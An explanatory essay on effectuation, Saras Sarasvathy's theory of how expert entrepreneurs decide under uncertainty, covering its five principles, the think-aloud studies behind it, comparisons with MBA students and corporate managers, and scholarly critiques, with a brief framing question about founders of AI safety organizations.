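# Effectuation: acting without forecasts, and whether founders of AI safety organizations should do it

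## What is effectuation, and how does it differ from planning?

Effectuation is a theory of how experienced entrepreneurs decide what to do when they cannot forecast the results. Saras Sarasvathy, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, set it out in a 2001 article, *Causation and Effectuation*. She derived it from a study in which expert entrepreneurs thought aloud while making decisions for an imaginary start-up. By her count, researchers have since published more than 700 articles on the subject, and educators around the world have based teaching materials on it.

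The theory contrasts two ways of deciding. Someone who uses causal logic, or causation, takes a goal as given, forecasts where each available course would lead, and picks the best means to the goal. Someone who uses effectual logic takes her means as given and chooses among the effects she could create with them. (In this literature, "causation" means this way of deciding, not cause and effect in general.) Causal logic is roughly what people mean by planning, and Perry and colleagues (2012) described it as the predominant model of entrepreneurial decision-making taught in many business schools. In the 2001 article, Sarasvathy wrote that causation depends on prediction and effectuation depends on control.

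Her illustration was an imaginary Indian restaurant called Curry in a Hurry. The causal version, which appears in the textbook *Effectual Entrepreneurship, Third Edition*, begins with market research on the restaurant trade in a chosen city. The founder uses the research to pick a location and divide the market into segments, then estimates the return from each segment to decide which to pursue. She designs a restaurant for those customers, raises the money, hires a team, and carries out her marketing plan. Nearly every step depends on a forecast from the step before. If her estimate of what office workers will pay for lunch is wrong, the location, the design and the size of the loan will be wrong too, and she will probably learn this only after spending the money.

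In the effectual version, the founder is a good Indian chef who is thinking of working for herself, and the outcome depends on who she is, what she knows and whom she knows. Suppose she has a home kitchen, very little money and a friend who works downtown. She might take lunch to the friend's office and see whether anyone orders more. If they do, she has a delivery service. If a café owner tastes the food and offers her a counter, she has a food stall. If her customers are more interested in the recipes than the meals, she might end up running a cooking school instead of a restaurant.

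Effectuation suits this example because a cook can sell one lunch at a time. A founder who needs a factory before her first sale can't start as cheaply. But the example does show that the planner works backward from a restaurant she has already imagined, while the chef works forward from what is already available, which is a kitchen and a friend.

### Risk, uncertainty and the conditions for effectuation

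To explain why someone might prefer to work forward, Sarasvathy draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. She explains the idea with three urns in her short book *Effectuation* (2024).

Take an urn with fifty green balls and fifty red ones. Nobody knows which color the next draw will bring, but everybody can agree that the chance of green is one half, and that a bet paying $10 on green is therefore worth $5 on average. Sarasvathy calls this risk. Now take an urn with an unknown number of balls in an unknown number of colors. A patient player can draw a ball, note its color, put it back and draw again. After 1,000 draws, 300 of them green, she can put the share of green balls at about 30 percent, give or take three points. Sarasvathy calls this uncertainty. Forecasting works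 here as well, though the player has to pay for all those draws. (On Knight's own two-way division this urn belongs with measurable risk, once someone has done the sampling.)

Knightian uncertainty is like drawing from an urn that could contain any kind of object. After a thousand draws, the player is no closer to an accurate estimate of what is left. She has no agreed basis for assigning probabilities, so she cannot calculate an expected value.

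A founder can't tell which urn she is drawing from. According to Sarasvathy, expert entrepreneurs decide in advance to treat the future as unpredictable when in doubt, because they would rather ignore a good forecast than trust a worthless one. She compares this with the presumption of innocence, under which courts accept that they will free some guilty people in order to avoid jailing innocent ones. One of her entrepreneurs reasoned that trusting a worthless forecast can lose a founder a great deal, whereas a founder who ignores a good one soon finds out. He added that in a predictable market, cleverer people with more money would probably have got there anyway. This argument depends on the founder finding out quickly and without losing much. Sarasvathy grants that entrepreneurs may overlearn the lesson and neglect forecasting where it would have worked.

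According to Sarasvathy, effectuation suits problems with three features. The first is an unknowable future. The second is goal ambiguity, meaning that founders lack clear or settled preferences about what they want to achieve. The third is isotropy, a term she takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, meaning that founders cannot tell in advance which information matters and which they can safely ignore.

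Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Organizations that Design Environments*, find all three in the early history of Starbucks. Howard Schultz was an executive at a housewares supplier when he came across the company, which then sold coffee beans but not coffee by the cup. Market data would have discouraged him, since Americans had gone from drinking 3.1 cups a day each in 1963 to fewer than 2 by the mid-1980s. Of the 242 people he asked for money, 217 turned him down. Even if he knew that he wanted to build a national business, he did not know whether it would be a chain of bean shops, a chain of coffeehouses or something in between. When he opened his first coffee bar, Il Giornale, customers disliked the nonstop opera, wanted chairs and asked for flavored coffee. Schultz varied the music, brought in chairs and refused the flavored coffee, but nothing available to him at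 the time could have confirmed that he had chosen the right requests to act on.

Knowing that Starbucks succeeded affects how we judge Schultz's decisions, as Sarasvathy and colleagues admit. Had he failed, people would now describe the same decisions as reckless and stubborn. The case is good evidence that a founder can face all three conditions at once, but weak evidence about how best to respond to them.

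The three conditions rest on the assumption that founders can change the environment they work in. Effectual founders act as though their surroundings were largely a product of what they and others do. Sarasvathy and colleagues compare this to making a patchwork quilt, as opposed to solving a jigsaw puzzle, where the picture already exists. A quilter starts with the patches she has, other people bring their own, and the pattern comes out of what they sew together. How well the comparison fits varies between cases and even within one. For example, a coffee company may be able to change what a city likes to drink, but it cannot do much about the weather in Brazil.

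### The five principles

Sarasvathy argues that people can control some outcomes without predicting them, though most people assume they can't. Her example is staying dry. A person can forecast rain accurately and stay indoors when it is coming, or carry an umbrella every day and ignore the forecast. She calls the umbrella strategy non-predictive control, which means influencing an outcome through things one already controls, without forecasting it. Someone who carries an umbrella doesn't need to know when it will rain, but does need to know that rain is the thing to guard against. A founder under real Knightian uncertainty may not know what to guard against.

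The five principles of effectuation apply the same idea to starting a venture. Sarasvathy's *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments* (2024), an article comparing effectuation with other methods for founders, pairs most of these principles with a worry that the founder can drop.

Under the bird-in-hand principle, founders start with what they have: who they are, what they know and whom they know. They list these means, ask what they could do with them, and begin on something they can start immediately, so they don't need to forecast which opportunity will be the biggest. Sarasvathy says that "doability trumps scalability", since a founder controls whether she can start but not whether the idea will grow. One set of means usually supports many ventures. People who are asked what they could do with an umbrella suggest a walking stick, a basket, a weapon or a work of art, and Sarasvathy adds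 that insurers and banks have used umbrellas as emblems. She concedes that founders may misjudge their own means, so nothing on the list is guaranteed to be worth much.

Affordable loss is the rule for choosing among those possibilities. A conventional investor estimates each project's future cash flows, adjusts them for risk and backs the project with the highest expected return. An effectual founder decides how much money, time and reputation she is able and willing to lose, and goes ahead only if she would lose no more than that if the venture failed. She doesn't need to forecast the return. *The Five Principles of Effectuation*, a guide from the Society for Effectual Action, points out that the limit depends on the person, not the venture, so two founders can properly reach different answers about the same idea, as can one founder at thirty and at fifty. When several projects fall within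 a founder's limit, Sarasvathy advises choosing one that would be worth doing even if it failed.

Under the crazy-quilt principle, founders build the venture with whoever commits money, work or another resource they would miss, and these partners get a say in what the venture becomes. A causal founder decides which investors, suppliers and customers she needs and then pursues them, whereas an effectual founder talks to many people and works with those who choose to commit. The effectual founder doesn't need to forecast who her competitors or customers will be. A detailed study of rivals would have little value because she doesn't yet know which market she will end up in, and she doesn't have to predict whether a customer will buy if he has already paid in advance. She still doesn't know, however, whether there are a thousand more customers like him.

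Under the lemonade principle, effectual founders treat surprises, including bad ones, as material to work with, so they don't need to forecast every contingency. Planners instead try to list what might go wrong and prepare for it. Sarasvathy gives the example of Paul Graham, who later founded the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. His company Artix tried to put art galleries online, but the galleries did not want to be online. Graham and his partners then noticed that their software for generating gallery websites could generate online shops if they added a shopping cart, so they made that change and the company became Viaweb. Most merchants did not want to sell online yet either, but Viaweb was already available when they changed their minds. Sarasvathy sees only a little effectuation in the story, mixed with other methods, and Viaweb also benefited from good timing.

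The pilot-in-the-plane principle is an outlook rather than a step. Sarasvathy's image is of people, not an autopilot, steering history, with a founder's committed partners as her copilots. This outlook replaces broad forecasts of where technology, demand or society is heading. It makes the largest claim of the five principles and offers the least practical guidance, but it explains why a founder might reasonably follow the other four without consulting trends. Its plausibility depends on how much of the relevant future she and her partners can affect.

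### The effectual cycle

*New market creation through transformation* (Sarasvathy and Dew, 2005) combines these ideas into a single process, drawing on the study of expert entrepreneurs and a history of the radio-frequency identification tag industry. The process is a loop that the Curry in a Hurry chef can follow.

On the first day the chef works alone. She takes stock of her means, thinks of a few things she could do with them, and discards any that risk more than she can bear to lose. On the second day she starts talking to people. Some conversations end without a commitment, and she puts that version of the idea on hold. Others end in a commitment, which adds to her means and makes her goals more definite. Suppose an office manager orders thirty vegetarian lunches every Friday and pays for a month in advance. The chef now has some working capital, a regular customer and access to the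 manager's acquaintances, so she can think of projects that were out of reach a week earlier. She also has a delivery time to meet and a vegetarian menu she did not choose, so the manager has helped to set her goals.

Sarasvathy and Dew describe these as two cycles that run at the same time, one of expanding resources and one of converging constraints. Each new partner lets the venture do more but also makes it harder to turn into something else. Eventually the constraints produce a recognizable product, firm or market. So the order in which partners join matters a lot. If a wedding planner had committed first, the chef might be running a catering company, and the office manager would have had to fit in with that.

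Surprises enter the loop the same way commitments do. If the landlord closes the chef's kitchen, the chef has a new constraint, and if a nearby church then offers her its kitchen, she has a new resource and perhaps new customers. Anyone can leave once they reach the limit of what they can afford to lose, and the process may stop without producing anything.

Sarasvathy claims that founders who work effectually will lose less when they fail, and that their successes are more likely to be new kinds of thing. She does not claim that all entrepreneurs work this way, that successful ones do, or that the method raises the odds of success for any particular venture. But a founder who loses little each time can make more attempts, and so has a better chance that one of them will work.

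### Prediction and control as separate choices

If founders can gain control without prediction, then how much they predict and how much they try to control are two separate choices. In 2006, Robert Wiltbank, Nicholas Dew, Stuart Read and Sarasvathy sorted theories of business strategy on a square, with emphasis on prediction along one side and on control along the other. Sarasvathy later renamed two of the four quadrants and called the result CAVE, after the initials of all four.

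| Name in 2006 | Name in CAVE | Emphasis on prediction | Emphasis on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Causal | High | Low |
| Adaptive | Adaptive | Low | Low |
| Visionary | Visionary | High | High |
| Transformative | Effectual | Low | High |

Sarasvathy and colleagues illustrate each quadrant with an imagined future for Starbucks, starting in 1987, when Schultz bought the company for $4 million and merged it with Il Giornale.

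A Starbucks that used causal reasoning would start from forecasts. Gourmet coffee was a $400 million niche in 1987, and analysts projected that it would grow about 14 percent a year, to $1 billion by 1994. The company would build shops, systems and staff to match that growth. If the forecast held, it should beat every rival. If a health scare turned people against coffee, it would be stuck with more shops, systems and staff than it needed.

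An adaptive Starbucks would watch what people already buy and respond quickly. Most of the coffee Americans drank in 1987 was instant or inexpensive ground coffee from a can, so the company would put a premium instant coffee on supermarket shelves. The product might do well, but today's market for premium coffee would probably never appear, because nobody was asking for it.

In the visionary version, Schultz knows what coffee ought to be and imposes it. He turns down flavored syrup, ice cream, bottled Frappuccino and airport counters run by other firms. Devoted customers might like this company more than the real Starbucks, but the brand would probably be worth much less.

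Under effectuation, Starbucks would consider what the merger has made possible. It has a roasting plant, expert roasters, more shops and more contacts. Jerry Baldwin, one of the original founders, also helped found a brewery, so the company might make coffee liqueur. It might also use its Italian connections to import kitchenware, and sell music to customers who like the atmosphere in its shops.

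These sketches explain the quadrants well, but they are weak evidence that the effectual one is better, because four proponents of effectuation wrote the endings. They assume, for instance, that none of the effectual company's failed experiments is large enough to threaten it, which is what a skeptic would want them to demonstrate. The real Starbucks used a mix of these approaches. Schultz had a hundred-page business plan that called for 125 stores within five years, and he described it as his team's bible. The company also eventually sold coffee liqueur, Italian pottery and jazz CDs.

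CAVE sorts methods as well as companies. Sarasvathy places asking for advice and feedback in the adaptive quadrant and the investor pitch in the visionary one. Market research belongs in the causal quadrant, and so, in her view, does lean startup, the method that the entrepreneur Eric Ries popularized in 2011. Instead of following a traditional business plan, its users break their plan into hypotheses about customers and test each one with an experiment. Sarasvathy considers this causal because someone who tests a hypothesis about customers still treats the market as something that already exists and is trying to predict it better. An effectual founder looks for a partner whose commitment will help make the market.

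In the same article, Sarasvathy says that starting from means is only one of five principles, and that an action is effectual to the extent that it reduces reliance on predictive information. Many accounts reduce effectuation to the advice to start with what you have, and the contrast between given goals and given means invites this misreading. A chef who starts with her own skills but then borrows against a five-year sales forecast is working mostly causally. Another chef may be set on feeding office workers and still work effectually by cooking only what customers have already paid for. On this reading, effectuation is a matter of degree, and a founder can be effectual about one decision and causal about the next. A firm goal does not rule it out either, although a founder who will not let partners alter the goal gives up a good part of the cycle.

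AI safety organizations are nonprofits and companies founded mainly to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. They might, for example, test new models for dangerous abilities, advise governments, or work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Their founders do not know when very capable AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align. This resembles the uncertainty Sarasvathy describes, but the founders start with a much more definite purpose than the chef does. Nobody appears to have studied effectuation among them, so any answer about whether they should use it has to rest on argument, the histories of particular organizations, and evidence from other kinds of venture.

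## What did the studies of expert entrepreneurs find?

The study behind the theory began in 1997. In *What Makes Entrepreneurs Entrepreneurial?*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, Sarasvathy describes traveling across 17 American states to meet 30 founders. Each spent about two hours making ten decisions for the imaginary start-up, set out over 17 pages, while saying every thought aloud. Researchers call recordings of this kind think-aloud protocols, and they transcribe and code them.

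She chose the method because entrepreneurs are good storytellers. A founder looking back can give an account he has polished for years, but one who has to talk while deciding has less chance to polish anything. Her doctoral supervisor, Herbert Simon, had helped found the study of expertise with research on chess masters. Such research had found habits of thought in other fields that people acquire through long practice and can teach to others, and she hoped to find such habits in founders.

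### The original study

Sarasvathy counted founders as experts if they had started at least one company, worked full-time as a founder for ten years or more, and taken at least one company public. She took names from the venture capitalist David Silver's list of the hundred most successful entrepreneurs of 1960 to 1985 and from the national winners of Ernst & Young's Entrepreneurs of the Year awards. She wrote to the 245 whose companies were public. Fifty-five letters came back because the addressee was unknown or dead, and 45 of the remaining 190 founders agreed to take part. She met 30 of them and saved the other 15 for a later study, because the answers had begun to repeat by about the twentieth recording. She couldn't analyze the responses of three of the 30, one of whom insisted on reading all the problems before solving any, which left 27.

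All 27 entrepreneurs were men, and nine in ten were American. On average they had founded seven ventures and spent almost 22 years working in them. Their companies made products as different as teddy bears and steel, and had annual sales between $200 million and $6.5 billion.

To avoid giving founders from any one industry an advantage, Sarasvathy invented a product called Venturing, a computer game in which players start and run a company. Participants had to imagine that they had created the game, planned to sell it with teaching material, and had a little money of their own. Her main results come from the first two of the ten problems. In the first, participants named possible customers and competitors, listed what they would want to know about them, explained how they would find out, and judged how far the company could grow. In the second, they received market research on three groups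 of potential buyers (20 million young adults, 30 million older adults and 200,000 educational institutions), including what people in each group were willing to pay. The research also included the estimated cost of selling through each channel, from $20,000 up front for the internet to as much as $1 million for retailers. Participants then chose whom to sell to, at what price and through which channel.

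Many of the founders wanted to start selling before they did any research. One said, "I'd just go try to sell it," and planned to do so before starting production. Another doubted at first that Venturing could support a huge company. He had recently published a book, so he chose its readers as his first customers and planned to ask his publisher for leads. As he talked, he thought of similar games for people who wanted a promotion, better grades or better negotiating skills, and by the end he could imagine a company worth several hundred million dollars. By Sarasvathy's count, the 27 founders defined the market for the same product in 18 different ways.

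### How many of the experts reasoned effectually?

To measure the pattern, Sarasvathy broke the transcripts into statements that each made a single point, and concentrated on how the founder would research the market. She and an outside coder, a cognitive scientist, sorted the statements independently. Proposals for surveys, focus groups or hired researchers counted as analysis. Test marketing and other systematic trial and error counted as testing. The rest counted as effectuation, except for 16 remarks about looking things up in published sources, which she left out.

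Of the 235 statements, 24 fell under analysis, 35 under testing and 176, or 75 percent, under effectuation. The two coders disagreed about only 22. To check that a few talkative founders had not skewed the result, Sarasvathy also ranked the three categories within each transcript and added up the ranks. Effectuation still scored highest, with 46 points against 20 for testing and 15 for analysis.

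Sarasvathy describes effectuation here as a catch-all for answers that fitted neither of the other categories. It included founders who would talk to people and develop a gut feeling, and others who would look for a partner or try to make a sale. The count is therefore strong evidence that these men distrusted formal market research, but weaker evidence that they agreed on an alternative. She worked out the details of the alternative by going back to the same transcripts, so the theory and its first evidence come from the same 27 people.

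Later accounts often give the result as a share of founders, but the share varies. In the abstract of *Effectual Reasoning in Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2001), Sarasvathy reported that over 63 percent of the founders used effectuation more than 75 percent of the time. In her 2008 book on the study, she wrote that more than 63 percent of the statements made by 74 percent of the founders (20 out of 27) were effectual. The book also lists how many statements of each type every founder made, and these counts fit the book's version. Twenty founders reached about 63 percent effectual statements, but only 13 (48 percent) were above 75 percent, and one more was exactly at 75 percent. The 2001 abstract appears to have swapped the two percentages.

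Another common figure, that 89 percent of experts reason effectually, comes from the 2008 book's summary of a later comparison with MBA students, 81 percent of whom reasoned causally. The safest number to quote from the original study is the 75 percent of statements about market research. Individual founders varied a lot. Seven made only effectual statements, though two of them made just two statements each. One founder made no effectual statements. Even so, the economist Lester Lave wrote in his foreword to the book that all the founders were effectuators.

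Sarasvathy used the second problem to compare the theory with founders' choices. Someone following a marketing textbook would pick adults over 25, the most valuable group in the research, and charge them between $100 and $150. Seven of the 27 founders chose that group, and four chose that price. Thirteen chose no group and began with a sales channel or a partner. For channels, 12 picked the internet, the cheapest option, and 11 picked a customer who would also be a partner. These results are strong evidence against the textbook prediction. They are weaker evidence for effectuation, because Sarasvathy's effectual prediction about price was that founders might choose any of the price ranges, which no answer could have contradicted.

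### Experts and MBA students

The original study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether these habits were specific to expert founders or whether anyone given the same problems would show them. *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compared the 27 experts with 37 MBA students. The students were 26 to 46 years old and had worked mainly as managers in large organizations, and 87 percent had never founded a company. A coder who did not know the hypotheses scored all the transcripts.

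| What participants did | 27 experts | 37 MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct potential markets identified by the whole group | 28 | 12 |
| Proposed buyers outside the groups in the market research | 12 people | 2 people |
| Talked about building the company as a whole | 21 people, 123 mentions | 4 people, 5 mentions |
| Raised costs or the money available | 24 people, 108 mentions | 16 people, 27 mentions |
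| Mentioned partnerships | 55%, 21 partnerships | 10%, 5 partnerships |
| Appealed to gut feeling, intuition or personal opinion | 9 mentions | 6 mentions |

The experts were also much more skeptical of the market research. According to the article's text, 15 experts and 2 students did not believe the numbers, but its table lists 14 and 3. Both groups rarely appealed to intuition, so the experts were not replacing the forecasts with hunches. The two groups also had different ideas about selling. Among those who chose to sell directly to customers, three of the six experts said they would do the selling themselves, while all eight students planned to recruit a sales force.

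Dew and colleagues did not test how people handle surprises, because adding an unexpected event would have made the sessions too long. The study therefore provides no evidence about the lemonade principle.

Some of its measures are also poor proxies for the principles they stand for. It measured affordable loss partly by counting how often people mentioned costs or the money available. But someone seeking the highest expected return also has to consider costs, and people can worry about money without deciding how much they could bear to lose. It measured reliance on means by counting references to personal experience, and someone who has founded seven companies has more experience to mention. The experts also talked more in general, which would raise almost all their counts, though it could hardly explain a gap of 123 mentions to 5.

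The article's most striking result is a chart in which the experts and students form two separate clusters. Each participant got a point for every answer typical of the experts. The chart includes only the items that had already shown a significant difference between the groups, so it was bound to show some separation.

Timing may also have affected the results. The founders made their recordings in 1997, and the students' ages and birth years suggest they made theirs in about 2005. Selling a computer game over the internet was a much more familiar idea by then, so the students may have read the same market research differently.

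In her undergraduate thesis, *Effectual Versus Predictive Logics in Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, Hatt (2018) repeated the comparison with five experts and five novices in Maine. Most of her results were similar, but they are weak evidence because the sample was small and she recruited participants through personal contacts.

Even if the difference is real, it has several possible causes. Unlike most of the students, the experts had founded companies. They were also about 20 years older on average, and the students were in the middle of a degree that teaches market research and planning. Dew and colleagues argue that inexperience alone cannot explain such a stark contrast, and they suspect that the MBA program produced part of it. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for effectuation as a form of expertise. If business schools teach students to reason causally, the experts might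 reason like anyone else who has not taken the course, and the difference would reflect the students' training rather than the experts' skill.

### Experts and corporate managers

A better comparison group would know business well but have little experience of starting companies. For *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (2018), Dew, Read and colleagues gave the same two problems to 34 executives who had spent an average of 14.8 years in large organizations. Eighty-five percent had never been part of a start-up. The researchers then compared the executives' answers with the original 27 transcripts.

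The executives mentioned the size of the market and their share of it an average of 1.85 times each, compared with 0.41 for the entrepreneurs. Fifteen of the 27 entrepreneurs mentioned partnerships, compared with 8 of the 34 executives. Thirteen entrepreneurs and three executives started from what they personally had, what they knew or whom they knew. As a group, the executives came up with 19 new markets and the entrepreneurs with 28. The paper calls the difference per person (1.59 against 2.37) significant, but the p-value is 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

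This comparison rules out general inexperience in business as an explanation, because the executives had plenty of experience and still reasoned differently. The difference could still come from age, since the executives were 41 on average and the entrepreneurs 55, or from the influence of business schools, since the researchers found the executives among the alumni of an executive education program. Dew and colleagues do not conclude that the entrepreneurs' approach is better. They think each group does what it has learned to do well, and that the executives' approach seems to suit stable markets where people can forecast accurately.

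Other research helps a little with the remaining explanations. Sarasvathy describes an unpublished 2003 dissertation in which Chuck Allen gave the two problems to MBA students with varying experience of entrepreneurship. The more experienced students used effectuation more. Since all of them were MBA students, being enrolled in an MBA program cannot explain the difference. She also cites Robert Wiltbank and Jeanne Liedtka's interviews with corporate managers who had led unusually strong growth. These managers sought control without prediction in many of the same ways as the expert founders, so the habit may come from building something new, whether or not that involves founding a company.

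*Entrepreneurial expertise and the use of control* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on age. The researchers surveyed 412 founders using four scenarios that differed in how predictable the situation was and how far the founder could influence it. In one, an engineer has invented a headset that responds to eye movements. In another, a manager takes over General Electric's home appliance brands. The researchers compared 65 expert entrepreneurs, 63 novices and 78 founders who had spent most of their careers in large companies. Scores for how well each person adjusted their use of control to the scenario averaged 2.81 for the expert entrepreneurs, 2.44 for the corporate veterans and 2.19 for the novices. The corporate veterans were on average about three years older than the expert entrepreneurs, so age alone cannot explain their lower scores. The groups did not differ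 in how well they adjusted their use of prediction.

In the same survey, founders with long experience of both start-ups and large companies scored 2.40, no better than the corporate veterans. This is awkward for the theory, because if founding companies reliably taught people when to rely on control, this group should have learned it too. Dew and colleagues speculate that corporate habits are hard to unlearn. The scores measure agreement with the theory about which strategy fits which scenario, and the researchers did not check whether people with higher scores ran better companies.

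### From how experts think to what works

Robert Baron replied to the comparison with MBA students in the same issue of the *Journal of Business Venturing*. His reply, *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision making* (Baron, 2009), reused the article's title and added that "Caution" was essential for now. He thought it reasonable to suggest that starting companies had changed how the experts think, but he saw "serious threats to internal validity" in a design that measured them only after they had founded companies. The experts may have learned to reason effectually, or they may always have reasoned that way and stayed in business because it suited them. Wealth and reputation could also have changed how they approach a new venture.

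Dew and colleagues concede much of this in their article. They acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that the experts had acquired their way of thinking through experience, that they cannot rule out age as an explanation, and that larger samples would make the findings easier to generalize. They explain that expert founders are hard to recruit and that think-aloud recordings take a long time to code. They chose MBA students because people without business training might have misunderstood terms such as "market segment," and the researchers could have mistaken this for a difference in reasoning. They also argue that the many statements in each transcript make up for the small number of people. This argument is only partly convincing, because a hundred statements from one founder can establish how he thinks, but any claim about expert founders in general still rests on 27 men.

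Even if experience does teach founders to reason effectually, that would not show that effectual reasoning makes a venture more likely to succeed, because the researchers studied only founders who had succeeded. This is survivorship bias. For example, if 800 founders worked effectually, 200 planned, and 1 percent of each group succeeded, eight of the ten successful founders would be effectual even though the method had made no difference. If planners were instead twice as likely to succeed as effectual founders, eight of the twelve successful founders would still be effectual.

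To find out whether the method helps, researchers would need to know how common it is among founders who failed. The MBA students can't replace them in the comparison, since most had never founded anything. Sarasvathy considered using unsuccessful entrepreneurs as a control group but decided against it. She argued that success is different from expertise, because expert founders often have failed companies behind them and a beginner can succeed the first time. This is a good reason not to sort people into successes and failures. But she had already selected her experts for one kind of success, taking a company public, which excluded founders who reasoned the same way but never got that far. She accepted this limitation and drew no conclusions about performance from the study. She wanted to show that expert founders had any habits in common, which many people doubted.

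The task could not provide the missing evidence either, because Venturing was imaginary. Nobody can check whether the founders were right to distrust the market research, or whether any of their 28 markets was worth entering, as researchers can check whether a chess expert's move is better than a novice's. Eighteen founders said the problems reminded them of their own experience, which suggests the task was reasonably realistic. But nobody had any money at stake, and a founder who says he would skip the research and start selling may behave differently when he has investors to persuade. Howard Schultz, after all, had a hundred-page business plan. Later researchers have used surveys to look for a link between effectuation and the performance of real ventures.

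A beginner who copies the experts' method will not have the same contacts or reputation, and starting from one's means is more attractive when one has a lot of them. Six of the experts chose a business school professor they already knew as their first customer. Sarasvathy picked a game about entrepreneurship to avoid favoring any industry, but a famous entrepreneur has an obvious advantage in selling one. The founder who planned to call his publisher did say that without one, he would find someone who had written a successful business book, convince him that Venturing was a great product, and get in through him.

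## Does effectuation explain how ventures are created?

Even an accurate account of how expert founders reason might not explain why their ventures came to exist. Sarasvathy and her co-authors have described the theory's purpose in different ways. Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues (2008) presented effectuation as a logic for designing things such as firms and markets. In her 2008 book, Sarasvathy denied that it is a theory of how entrepreneurs do or should act. Elsewhere she wrote that it explains the creation of firms. Kitching and Rouse (2020) compared these statements in *Contesting Effectuation Theory* and concluded that the theory's aims are ambiguous. That ambiguity makes the theory hard to criticize, because its defenders can answer an objection to one aim by appealing to another.

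### Twelve criteria for a theory

In *Effectuation as Ineffectual?*, Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015) treated effectuation as an explanation and graded it against twelve criteria, grouped into three stages of building a theory.

| Stage | What a theory should do | Main complaints about effectuation |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Build on earlier research and sound observation | Repeats older ideas without credit; rests on a small, unusual sample |
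| Explain | Specify its parts, how they interact and where it applies; reach stable states; offer propositions; make reasonable assumptions; use sound logic | Omits competitors; describes how the parts interact but not why; has no stable states |
| Establish | Be testable, spread among researchers and help practitioners | Hard to test; a small group of authors; some advice obvious, some risky |

They found "some failure" on eight criteria and outright failure on one, stable states, which requires the parts of a theory to hold steady long enough to be measured. They called the other three, all in the last stage, indeterminate. But they praised the theory for having few redundant parts and being easy to teach.

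Several of these complaints are about academic credit. Founders were making do with what they had, improvising and limiting their losses long before 2001, and other researchers had written about it. The complaints about explanation matter more, because an old idea can still explain how ventures are created.

One problem is that the theory rarely specifies whether a factor helps or hurts a founder's chances. According to Arend and colleagues, starting with more money and contacts might raise her chances because she can do more, or lower them because she has less need to be inventive. Effectuation is compatible with both results, so it explains neither.

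Another criticism is that the theory assumes whatever founders make will be worth more to customers than it costs to produce. Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2016) deny assuming this in *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)*, and suggest that committed partners can do much of the selection that theorists usually assign to the market. This is only a partial answer. The Curry in a Hurry chef can tell from the office manager's advance payment that one customer values her lunches at that price, but not whether the price covers her costs or whether the café next door will copy her menu. Competitors she can't yet identify can still put her out of business.

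The most ambitious criticism of effectuation is that it is true by definition. Arend and colleagues argue that the only rational thing to do under uncertainty is to gather information and stay flexible, and when resources are scarce, to protect what one has and look for more. Since effectuation consists of these responses, they say, no observation could refute it. This goes too far. MBA students and corporate managers given the same imaginary start-up as the expert founders often responded differently, so the claim that experts reason in a distinctive way could have turned out false. The criticism is stronger against the claim that effectual reasoning works, because the theory doesn't specify what kind of success would count.

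### The defenses from pragmatism and process

The *Academy of Management Review*, which had published the critique, printed four replies in 2016. Read and colleagues argued that the critics had applied the wrong philosophy of science, because they consider effectuation a pragmatist theory. On their account, a pragmatist sees a world that people are still making and asks whether a theory is useful, whereas a positivist assumes a world with stable states and asks whether a theory is true.

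Even if they are right, they still need much of the evidence the critics were asking for, because finding out whether a theory is useful requires comparing people who use it with people who don't. Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2016) noted in their rejoinder, *Effectuation, Not Being Pragmatic or Process Theorizing, Remains Ineffectual*, that Reuber, Fischer and Coviello, who also defended effectuation on pragmatist grounds, had acknowledged a lack of evidence that it affects what entrepreneurs do.

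Read and colleagues also accused the critics of ignoring most of the research. By their count, the critique had cited 26 relevant works and missed 85, or 77 percent of the literature. Arend and colleagues replied that they had deliberately kept to a list of leading journals. Read and colleagues' longer list of works shows that effectuation interested many researchers, but it is weak evidence that the theory is sound. It includes 28 empirical studies, half of which had samples of fewer than ten. By Arend and colleagues' count, only one of the studies supported the superiority of effectuation over causation. As evidence of practical value, Read and colleagues cited sales of more than 10,000 textbooks and a website among the 750,000 most popular in the world. These figures measure interest in the theory rather than its benefit to founders.

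Gupta, Chiles and McMullen offered a different defense in *A Process Perspective on Evaluating and Conducting Effectual Entrepreneurship Research* (2016). They distinguish variance theories, which explain differences in an outcome by differences in other variables, from process theories, which explain how something develops through a sequence of events. A variance theory of restaurants might relate their survival to the founders' savings, while a process theory might trace how a chef's first customer led to her second and changed what she cooked. Gupta and colleagues consider effectuation a process theory. They point out that the word "process" or its plural appears more than 90 times in Sarasvathy's 2001 article, though Arend and colleagues replied that they had used the word 94 times themselves. Gupta and colleagues call it a "category mistake" to judge effectuation by the standards of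 a variance theory.

According to the rejoinder, effectuation also fails to qualify as a process theory, partly because it does not make the order of events critical. This seems wrong about the effectual cycle, where the order in which partners join helps shape the company. Effectuation therefore explains at least how the same starting point can lead to different companies.

But if effectuation is a process theory, as this defense holds, its early evidence hardly tested it. Gupta and colleagues looked at eleven empirical studies of effectuation from 1998 to 2009 and found that none had collected detailed data on events as they unfolded. A two-hour recording about an imaginary company cannot show how a real one develops over several years. Gupta and colleagues considered later work on product development in small firms a step in the right direction, but an exception.

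Arend and colleagues also argued that experts should need effectuation less than beginners do, because effectuation is for people facing uncertainty and expertise should reduce uncertainty. This argument holds only if experience reduces every kind of uncertainty. Someone who has founded seven companies may know a lot about hiring and contracts and still not know whether anyone wants the eighth company's product.

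### What the founder's circumstances explain

Kitching and Rouse think effectuation leaves out much of what makes a new venture possible. As critical realists, they explain events partly by underlying social forces that people may not notice. They divide these forces into structure (such as class, gender, race and markets) and culture (the norms that shape what people consider normal or legitimate). They argue that because effectuation concentrates on how founders decide, it overstates their power over what happens.

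Their main example is class, which they trace through all five principles. A founder's family background affects her savings, schooling and skills, and therefore the means she starts with. It also affects whom she meets, and so who might commit to her venture. It influences how much she is willing to invest, how well she can exploit a surprise, and how much of the future she can shape with her partners. Norms also affect whether it occurs to her to start a company and whether others take her seriously when she does.

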